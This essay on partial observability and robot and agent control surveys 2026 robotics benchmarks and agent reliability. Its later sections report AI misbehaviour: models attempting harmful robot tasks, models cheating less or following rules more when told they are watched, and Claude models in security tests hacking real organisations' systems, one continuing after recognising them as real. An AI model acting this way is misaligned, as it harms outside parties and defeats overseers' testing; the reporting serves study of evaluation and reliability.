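An old observation can help because the robot had drifted less when it was made. Using observations with a fixed delay matched chunking on Libero-90, but gave only half of chunking's improvement on the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues attribute most of the remaining improvement to an averaging effect, since a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages.

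It is also unclear how often robot tasks meet the stability condition. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action in 12 simulated manipulation tasks, then replayed the following actions unchanged. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states and clearly grew in 3–31%, depending on the task and where the states came from. In the rest, the trend was too weak or uncertain to classify, usually because the deviation changed by less than a factor of two.

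Over the first eight steps, deviations showed clear growth in 40–85% of states. They typically grew quickly and then levelled off. This is less favourable than the chunking theorem assumes, but very different from the sustained exponential growth in the lower bounds.

### Demonstrations that include mistakes

When a system is open-loop unstable, chunking doesn't help, and the learner needs different data. Zhang and colleagues study noise injection, which adds random disturbances to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out but records the actions the expert intended. On the two machines, a single push away from x = 0 would reveal the expert's response.

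They prove that noise injection avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system and the dynamics and policies are smooth. With half the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the bound is

J_run ≤ constant × (T / σ²) × J_demo

J_run is the squared deviation of the learned policy's run from the expert's, J_demo is the policy's squared error on the demonstrations, T is the horizon and σ is the size of the noise. More noise lowers the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is. The noise needn't cover every direction equally, because it pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest.

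The clean demonstrations matter because noise can keep the robot away from the expert's normal path. When the state has many dimensions, random pushes nearly always move the robot some distance from that path, so a policy could fit every noisy demonstration and still be wrong on the path itself.

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects corrections instead:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
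2. Run that policy, and have the expert say what it would have done in the states the policy reaches.
3. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

DAgger collects an expert's corrections for the mistakes the policy makes. The expert must stay available and give the right action without being in control, which is difficult for a person who normally operates the robot by feel. DAgger also requires running a policy that may still be bad. A related method, DART, leaves the expert in control but adds noise that resembles the learned policy's errors.

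### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a walking Humanoid. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each demonstration lasted up to 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected their data in five rounds, while noise injection collected all of it before training.

On HalfCheetah, injecting large enough noise made behaviour cloning much better, about as good as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than either. The researchers attribute this to poor runs by the learned policy in DAgger and overly aggressive noise in DART. They had to use much less noise on Humanoid than on HalfCheetah because the Humanoid falls over, which ends the demonstration.

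Two variations on HalfCheetah support the theory. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one was catastrophic at high noise levels, where the noise changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chunking had helped the robot hang a tool, but it made performance on HalfCheetah much worse, probably because HalfCheetah has no built-in controller to keep its body on course during a chunk.

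These experts could freely give a correct action in any state, and a fall did no damage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots. A person threading a needle, for example, might not be able to recover from the noise.

### Learning by practice

These lower bounds also don't apply to an agent that practises by reinforcement learning, because it sees the effects of its own commands. It could tell which machine it had after one attempt with x away from 0. The HalfCheetah and Humanoid experts learned this way, so practice can produce policies that control unstable bodies, at least in a simulator that allows many failures. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how much practice helps in continuous control generally.

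Agents trained this way also don't seem to need long chunks. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the best robot policies trained with reinforcement learning replan as often as possible, and so do the best ones that plan with a model of the system. It is mainly imitation learning policies that deliberately act for long periods without using new observations. This fits the idea that chunks compensate for a policy that hasn't learned to correct its own errors.

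### When the robot needs to look

A robot executes each chunk without using new observations, which is a problem when part of the state is hidden. An agent in the tiger problem that commits to the chunk "listen, listen, open the left door" chooses the door before it hears anything. Its expected reward is −47, compared with about 4 if it waits until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other. Similarly, if a plug slips out of a robot's gripper at the start of a half-second chunk, the robot continues the insertion motion with an empty gripper until the chunk ends.

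But a chunk can also make up for missing memory. Lazzati and colleagues describe people who paused after gripping a drawer handle, perhaps to check their grip, before pulling. The image barely changes during the pause, so the latest image alone doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or is nearly over. A policy that receives only that image learns to wait or pull at random. A chunk that starts before the pause can include the whole wait and the pull that follows.

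Shortening the chunks lets the robot react sooner, but this only helps if it reacts well. Goyal found almost no states in which a deviation grew during a chunk but clearly shrank when the policy replanned at every step. Replanning often slowed the growth without reversing it. These policies had learned from ordinary demonstrations, with little or no practice at recovering, so the extra observations gave them information they hadn't learned to use.

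## What robots could do by late 2026

Robots that handle objects, a skill roboticists call manipulation, must deal with hidden state and continuous actions at once. A robot lifting a glass must choose how hard to squeeze, and the right force depends on the friction between the glass and its fingers, which a camera can't measure.

Suppose the glass weighs half a kilogram and the gripper has two fingers. Each finger has to press with a force of at least

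N = mg / 2μ

Here mg is the weight of the glass, about 4.9 newtons, and μ is the coefficient of friction. If the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons. If it is wet and μ is 0.2, each finger has to press with about 12.3 newtons. A robot that always uses 15 newtons won't drop either glass, but it may break a thin-walled one.

The robot could instead squeeze gently, lift the glass a few millimetres and check whether it slips. This takes time but gives the robot information, as listening does in the tiger problem. It works only if the robot can detect slipping and its policy has learned to respond.

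Tight fits, such as a plug going into a socket, are harder still because the gripper and the plug often block the camera's view of where the plug meets the socket. A plug caught on the rim can look the same as one that is aligned but stiff, although the first needs a small sideways movement and the second needs a harder push.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do in February 2026. One robot had inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds each time. The review found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and much of the view is blocked. Physical Intelligence's robot had unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training had covered that particular lock. The robot succeeded about 52% of the time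 on average across a set of similarly difficult tasks.

Robots were much better at getting around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain report that they were already delivering food in several cities and carrying goods through warehouses. A delivery robot can usually succeed by not touching anything, so it rarely needs to know how slippery or fragile an object is.

Robots could also pick items reliably in warehouses designed around them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Amazon's Vulcan handles items as different as books and bags of sweets. It works in an area without people and calls for human help when it can't handle something. Homes lack these controlled surroundings and usually have no one on call to help the robot.

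### From images to movements

Many of the robots tested in 2026 used the vision-language-action models described earlier. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the approach to RT-2, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. They took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it output gripper positions and rotations instead of text.

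The original training gives the model general knowledge, such as what a mug looks like and what "put it in the sink" means, and the demonstrations teach it how to move. RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters and could output only one to three commands per second. Later models are smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, and the largest in wide use have about 15 billion.

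A newer kind of model starts from a video generator instead. The developer mimic robotics argues that a model trained on still pictures and text has to learn how objects move almost entirely from robot demonstrations, which are scarce and expensive. A video generator has already learned a lot about movement. In mimic's system, FLUX-mimic, the video model predicts how the scene will develop, and an action decoder turns that prediction into robot movements.

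According to its developer, mimic robotics, FLUX-mimic can in favourable cases learn some tasks from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, while earlier methods needed 30 hours or more. Mimic has tested the system at its partner, the carmaker Audi.

Predicting video should help a robot anticipate that a pushed bottle will topple. It helps less with hidden properties, such as how hard a hand is squeezing, because ordinary video doesn't record them. A predicted video is a single guess about what will happen. A robot unsure whether a box is full or empty would need at least two predictions, with a probability for each, to approximate a belief state.

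NVIDIA reports that a version of its video model Cosmos 3 ranked first among robot policies on RoboArena, a comparison on physical robots, when the company wrote its technical report. On NVIDIA's simulation leaderboard, a small Cosmos 3 policy succeeded in 41%, 35% and 25% of attempts on three groups of tasks. A model can therefore rank first in one comparison and fail most attempts in another.

### The developers' own results

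π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, combines the two approaches. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a language model with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million. While the robot works, a separate video-trained or similar world model generates pictures of what the scene should look like after the next stage of the task, and π0.7 uses them as goals.

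Its training data also has labels for the quality and speed of each demonstration. The labels let the model learn from a clumsy demonstration without treating it as an example of good work, so it kept improving as lower-quality data was added. Without the labels, adding such data made the model worse.

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on a pair of industrial arms for which it had collected no folding data. The arms folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate. According to the company, this matched experienced human operators who were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

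π0.7 did less well when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It failed on its own but succeeded when a person coached it through each step. The coaching supplied the order of the steps, so this result says more about the robot's ability to carry out short instructions than about its ability to plan.

It is also unclear how new the air-fryer task was. Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus others from a public dataset. The Decoder points out that in the public data, a robot opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The company accepts that with so much training data, nobody can be certain which tasks are new to the model.

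Other developers' headline figures range from 40% to 99%, but they come from very different tests:

| Model | Reported success | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | 80% at folding T-shirts on a robot with no folding data | One task, chosen by the developer |
| GEN-1 (Generalist) | 99% | Selected tasks |
| GR00T 2 (NVIDIA) | 40% with no demonstration, 95% with five | A set selected by performance |
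| WALL-OSS-1.0 (X Square Robot) | 55.1% across 312 tasks | Chosen by evaluators |

These figures don't show that GEN-1 is better than WALL-OSS-1.0. A developer that picks its own tasks can leave out any its robot can't do, whereas the 312 tasks picked by evaluators probably include many that the robot had never practised.

Selecting tasks by performance can raise a score even if every task is equally difficult. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any of many tasks, and its developer tries each task ten times. If the developer keeps only the tasks with at least nine successes, the average success rate on those tasks will be about 92%. In new trials of the same tasks, the average would fall back to about 70%.

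GR00T 2's improvement from 40% to 95% suggests that a few demonstrations can make a large difference. But the higher figure applies only where someone has shown the robot what to do. The owner of a household robot would have to demonstrate each new job or accept performance closer to the lower figure.

Small numbers of trials add uncertainty. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. Many tests use fewer trials. A robot with a true success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Being reasonably sure that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure.

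Robot trials are slow to run because a person usually has to put everything back after each one. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots. The article also reports that there were almost no independent tests of the leading American companies' models, apart from π0.5, an older model that Physical Intelligence had released openly.

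### Tests that several models share

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) is a shared test on a real robot arm. Four models used the arm to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People did the same job better by controlling the same arm and gripper remotely (teleoperation), so the robot's hardware can't explain the difference.

The main score compares the average time per item, in a way that also counts failures. If the robot loses an item where it can't recover it, the item counts as taking 240 seconds, the longest time allowed. Suppose a person always takes 10 seconds, and a robot takes 20 seconds on 80% of items and loses the rest. The robot's average is

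0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 240 = 64 seconds

By this measure, the robot is 6.4 times slower than the person, although it takes only twice as long when it succeeds. In May 2026, the best of the four models was about seven times slower than people.

The ranking also depended on the measure. A small model called ACT came third on average time but first when Arkhangelskiy measured how often a model would beat a person on a single item. The top two models by average time were too close to rank. All four models had received only their standard fine-tuning, so specialists might have improved their performance.

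On PhAIL's later leaderboard, human teleoperators had a reliability of 94.7%, compared with 71.2% for the best robot model and 64.1% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. People failed about one time in 19, and the best robot model about two times in seven. The people controlled the same robot arm, so better control could prevent most of the robot's failures without changing the hardware.

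It was surprising that a general-purpose model came so close to the best specialised one. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. *Understanding Robots* found that it got there by excelling at tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, where the best specialised models were stronger, so another model could have ranked first if RoboDojo had included a few more precision tasks.

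### General-purpose models at the controls

Two months before GPT-6 Astra's release, general-purpose models were poor at moving a robot directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic tested several on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. MolmoAct, a specialised model, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots.

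Many of the general-purpose models' failures came from failing to locate objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could move over the gripper's camera image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which colour the whole image by distance, made little difference, so the models apparently needed precise information about one point more than a fuller picture.

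The models showed the same weakness when they steered a walking robot by sending speeds and turning rates to a ready-made walking controller. Of all the aids the researchers tried, a compass reading helped most consistently. In POMDP terms, the compass let the models observe a part of the state, the robot's heading, that they had been failing to work out from their history.

In trials with a real robot, one model saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered the robot toward the door until the researchers stopped it. Another judged that a small bin was safely to one side, but the robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with its leg. None of the models completed a lap of the office corridors, usually because they lost track of whether the robot had already turned a corner.

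The models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model generated a command, which took 2.5 to 5 seconds. In real time, a legged robot would need about 83 commands per second, or roughly 200 to 400 in that interval, so it would fall over before the second command arrived. An arm bolted to a table can wait for its next command, as long as nothing around it moves.

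OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Robocurve, a company that tests AI models on real robots, told Understanding Robots that Astra succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra specified the gripper's positions itself, without a specialised robot model, but it still paused for several seconds between movements.

General knowledge can partly make up for a lack of robot training. When someone covered a bowl with a sheet of paper, Generalist's GEN-1.5 removed the paper without being told to, and so did Claude Opus 5, which had no specialised controller. GEN-1.5 took seven seconds and Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes.

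More capable models can also do more harm. In September 2026 Robocurve asked three models to carry out dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and the specialised model MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. MolmoAct2 did little harm mainly because it was bad at the tasks. Fable refused every request to stab a doll, but the two general-purpose models, Astra and Fable, attempted 158 of 160 trials on the other four tasks.

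In 25 of the 300 trials, the arm overheated and the attempt ended. Motor temperature is another part of the state that a camera image doesn't show.

### Handing the movements to a lower layer

A general-purpose model can leave continuous control to a lower layer, such as a walking controller, a specialised robot model or a program it has written itself. The general-purpose model then makes a few decisions in words or code, and the lower layer produces the many numbers that the motors need.

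When the lower layer is a specialised model, results depend on when the general-purpose model overrides it. Berman and colleagues let each language model accept, change or replace the movements MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, this worked far better than having the language models control the robot directly, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often and did worse than two older Claude models. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview's corrections led to a substantial number of successes.

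A program can react much faster than the model that wrote it, because it reads the sensors and adjusts the motors without waiting for the model to reply. But the model has to anticipate what the program will encounter. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues tested models that control robot arms by writing such programs. Performance fell when the models had to combine many basic commands instead of calling ready-made functions for whole movements, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

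Fu and colleagues also found that the models wrote worse programs when given raw camera images. They did better when a second model provided a text description of the scene and of what had changed after each step. The text leaves out most of the image but keeps what the program needs, much as a belief state leaves out irrelevant parts of the history.

In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, a language model improves the control program in advance and is not used while the robot is working. The finished programs succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials on simulated tasks with altered objects, goals or layouts. Two older vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in none. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that code can handle some changes that cause a policy trained on demonstrations to fail.

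Changing the software between the model and the robot can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms, then repeated the test with tools that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results:

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
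|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With the original controls, half the attempts failed, so each success cost about $329. The new tools reduced this to $12.72 without any change to the model. Standing up three bottles still took four minutes, which is slow, and cost more than most employers would pay a person to do it.

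In a November 2026 test, Robocurve let a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, write its own tools and send several moves per turn. Its score rose from 66% to 97%. The scoring gives partial credit and the tasks are from an easy tier, so 97% doesn't mean the model can finish 97% of ordinary manual jobs.

Sending several commands at once has the same drawback as action chunking. This matters little when only three bottles and the robot's arms are moving, but if a bottle started to roll halfway through a sequence, the robot would continue with a plan that no longer fitted the scene.

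Touching objects also remains difficult for robots with a lower control layer. In another November test, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts and scoring 71.0 with partial credit.

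All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but they struggled to pick things up. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they together placed only five dishes in the rack, and none of them got any laundry to the washing machine. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. The instruction gave the models a hidden fact about the dish, but they still had to choose a suitable force at each moment of contact, which is a continuous control problem.

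### Faster than the champions

In a few narrow tasks, machines handle continuous control better than any person. In 2022 Peter Wurman and colleagues presented Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat four of the world's best players at a realistic racing game. It adjusted the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. The game gave it a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, so the task had continuous actions but little hidden state.

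Drone racing involves more hidden state. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues introduced Swift, a small drone that had to work out its position and speed from an onboard camera and motion sensors. It trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the researchers had added errors modelled on those from real flights. Swift then raced three human champions around a real course and won 15 of 25 races.

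Swift's success shows that an agent can handle partial observability and continuous actions at very high speed. But the hidden quantities in a race are few and well understood. The gates don't move, the laws of flight are easy to simulate, and the drone only has to avoid touching things. Each new camera image also corrects the drone's estimate of its position. A robot emptying a kitchen cupboard has to touch hundreds of different objects, and many of their important properties are hidden until it touches them.

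Swift was also less adaptable than its opponents. A human pilot whose drone survives a crash can keep flying, but Swift hadn't learned to recover. Its vision system depended on the course looking much as it had before, so a change in the lighting could have made it fail.

At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in less time than the human world record. Understanding Robots reports that the robots in the race didn't slow down after the finish as a person would. They ran into a barrier, and one caught fire.

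## Why hidden state makes agents harder to predict

Most of the robot results in the previous section are success rates. A success rate doesn't show which attempts will fail or how much damage a failure will do, and anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs to know both.

### Reliability and predictability

An agent's reliability has four parts:

- **Success rate:** the share of attempts in which it completes the task.
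- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way.
- **Robustness:** whether it does equally well after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request.
- **Size of the worst failure:** how much harm it can do when it goes wrong.

An agent is predictable if an outsider can say in advance what it will do. An unreliable agent can still be predictable. If a robot drops every wet glass, its owner knows to dry the glasses first.

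*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers. In GAIA, it answers questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The researchers ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

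If an agent's chance of completing a task is p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, although with only five runs per task, luck would raise its measured score to about 0.23. Both agents have the same success rate, but the first agent's owner can give the 40% of tasks it fails to a person, while the second agent's owner has to check every task.

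Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request, which fits the earlier point that an agent's actions can depend on the exact text of its record. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways.

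Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean whether an agent's confidence matches its results. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong. A model that is 80% confident about every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

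These results come from two tests, each run with one harness. The newest models in the study predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers report harm separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

### The argument from hidden state

The case that hidden state makes agents harder to predict has four premises:

1. Deployment hides facts that matter.
2. The agent's behaviour then depends on its own estimate of those facts, which outsiders can't read directly.
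3. Tests sample only some of the hidden conditions the agent will meet.
4. Errors carry forward into later steps.

If all four are true, an average test score doesn't settle how the agent will behave in deployment.

### Facts that deployment hides

A customer-service agent can't see whether the person writing to it owns the account. A developer might give the agent more information, just as a compass reading helped language models steer a walking robot. With less to guess, the agent is usually easier to predict.

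But some facts, such as what a customer intends to do with a refund, aren't in any database. The information developers supply can also be false. In the security tests Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, described below, the instructions contained false information about the models' surroundings, and the people running the tests didn't know it was false.

### An estimate that outsiders can't read

In the tiger problem, anyone who has heard the same growls can calculate the agent's belief and predict its next action. A neural network is harder to predict because its estimate of the hidden state is spread across internal numbers, and nobody has a list of what those numbers mean.

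Researchers can sometimes extract an agent's estimate of the hidden state with a probe, as Allchin did. But the networks Allchin probed had only about 63,000 parameters, and Allchin could train the probe because the true state was available at every step. A company that deploys an agent on live websites has no such record.

An outsider could instead work out what the agent should believe given what it has seen. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Werewolf, a game in which three of the nine players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. A separate program calculated the probability of each player's role. When the agents received these probabilities, the werewolves' opponents won 39% of games instead of 20.5%, but the agents' actions matched those implied by the probabilities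 only about 21% of the time.

Some of the mismatches may have been sensible, since a player can have good reasons to bluff or to trust what someone said. The program's probabilities also didn't measure the agents' own estimates. Still, an observer who relied on them would usually have predicted the wrong action. Gao and colleagues also couldn't explain the higher win rate. Giving the probabilities only to the werewolves helped the werewolves' opponents more than giving them only to those opponents did.

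Language-model agents often write out their reasoning, which makes them easier to understand than a robot's control network. Anthropic used this text to find out what its models had identified as their targets. But the text appears only after the agent has started working, and it may leave out factors that affect the agent's choice.

### How limited training hides part of a visible task

Tests and training both cover a limited set of situations. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limited coverage makes a task partially observable even if the agent can see everything in front of it.

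Their main example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to choose one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the game. A wrong guess loses the agent 1 point, and it guesses again with the same picture, up to 20 times. The picture determines the label, so in principle the state is fully visible.

The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to choose one label for each picture and stick to it, which is the best policy for an agent that knows the right label. Given a new picture, it was either right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer until the game ended.

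Suppose that, after training, the evidence about a new picture leaves a 64% chance that it shows a T-shirt, 16% a shirt, 16% a coat and 4% a dress. The agent could play in several ways:

| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Always guess "T-shirt" | −7.2 |
| Guess at random, with the same probabilities every time | About −2.2 |
| Try the labels from most to least likely, without repeating any | −0.6 |

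The first policy loses 20 points in 36% of games. The last policy loses 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on which label is right. The random policy is for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, without a time limit, such an agent should choose each label in proportion to the square root of the probability that the label is right, which here means 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%.

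All three policies immediately guess correctly on the training pictures, where the agent is certain of the label. Their training scores are therefore identical, but on the new picture one policy loses 12 times as many points as another.

The general version is called the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). Many possible environments M fit the agent's training data D. At the start of each episode, the epistemic POMDP picks one of them with probability P(M | D) and doesn't tell the agent which. The hidden state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state, and the agent observes only s. A policy π then has an expected reward of

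J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is its expected reward in environment M. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected reward in the new situations it will face, as long as the initial assumptions about which environments are likely are correct. To perform well in a new situation, the agent therefore has to treat its own ignorance as hidden state and learn from what happens as it acts.

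*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of an agent that can see a whole maze from above. If the agent misjudges a new maze and walks into a wall, it keeps walking into the wall, because the picture hasn't changed and so it makes the same choice again.

A policy can also be the best one in almost every environment and still be a bad choice. In one of the proofs, an action earns 1 point per step in a common environment and loses a large amount in a rare one. If the rare environment has a probability of 1% and the loss is 200 points, always taking the action loses 1.01 points per step on average. Choosing at random between that action and doing nothing loses half as much. Yet a policy that always takes the action would have a 90% chance of getting a perfect score when tested in ten randomly chosen environments.

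More tests would help, but only if the test environments come from the same mix as those in deployment, and customers, websites and software change. An ordinary test also cannot vary whether the agent is being tested, which is another hidden condition.

### Whether it is a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. Whether the agent is in a test is a hidden part of the state, but the agent can guess from clues such as an implausible company name or data that looks artificial. If its behaviour depends on that guess, testers mostly see what it does when it thinks it is being tested.

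Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for when an agent behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such an agent would be equally predictable however good it was at spotting tests.

Models were already fairly good at spotting tests in 2025, when Joe Needham and colleagues asked them to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Neo Research had found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

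Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. According to cheema, Anthropic reports the share of audit transcripts in which a model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

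Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

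In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a larger experiment with ten mostly older models. The models followed a rule between 5 and 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. The gap varied with the model and with the value that the rule asked it to set aside, such as sympathy. The researchers worded the rules differently for different values, which may explain part of the variation between values.

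OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

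The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, perhaps they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the results suggest that testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by simply lowering every score, because the error can go in either direction.

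### What three models took their targets to be

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

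Each model's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests, the internet was available. The three models reached different conclusions about what they had found:

| Model | What it first took its target to be | What it did when evidence pointed the other way |
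|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company in the exercise, which shared its name with a real one | Recognised in every run that the systems were real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Part of the simulation | Suspected early on that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal research model (one run) | Part of the simulation | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

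Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, and it never reconsidered. Its actions affected 15 real systems, and when outside systems responded, it took the responses for scripted parts of the exercise.

Even an agent that reasons correctly can keep a strong initial belief despite considerable evidence against it. Suppose an agent's instructions make it 99.9% sure it is in a simulation, and it then sees something 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should still be 98% sure of this belief.

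But being 98% sure may not be enough to justify acting, just as 85% wasn't enough to open a door in the tiger problem. If harming a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as completing the exercise is good, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure that it is in an exercise. Anthropic likewise judges that Mythos 5 went too far, regardless of what it believed about its environment.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to explain by mistaken belief. It recognised that the systems were real, and in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Someone who knew only that the model had identified the systems as real might well have expected it to stop.

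Only the most recent of the three models stopped, which could mean that newer models handle such situations better, but Anthropic warns that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. It also thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but they were switched off for these tests.

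The six runs were about one in every 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and those runs would hardly have changed an average score over all the runs.

### A hundred steps at 99%

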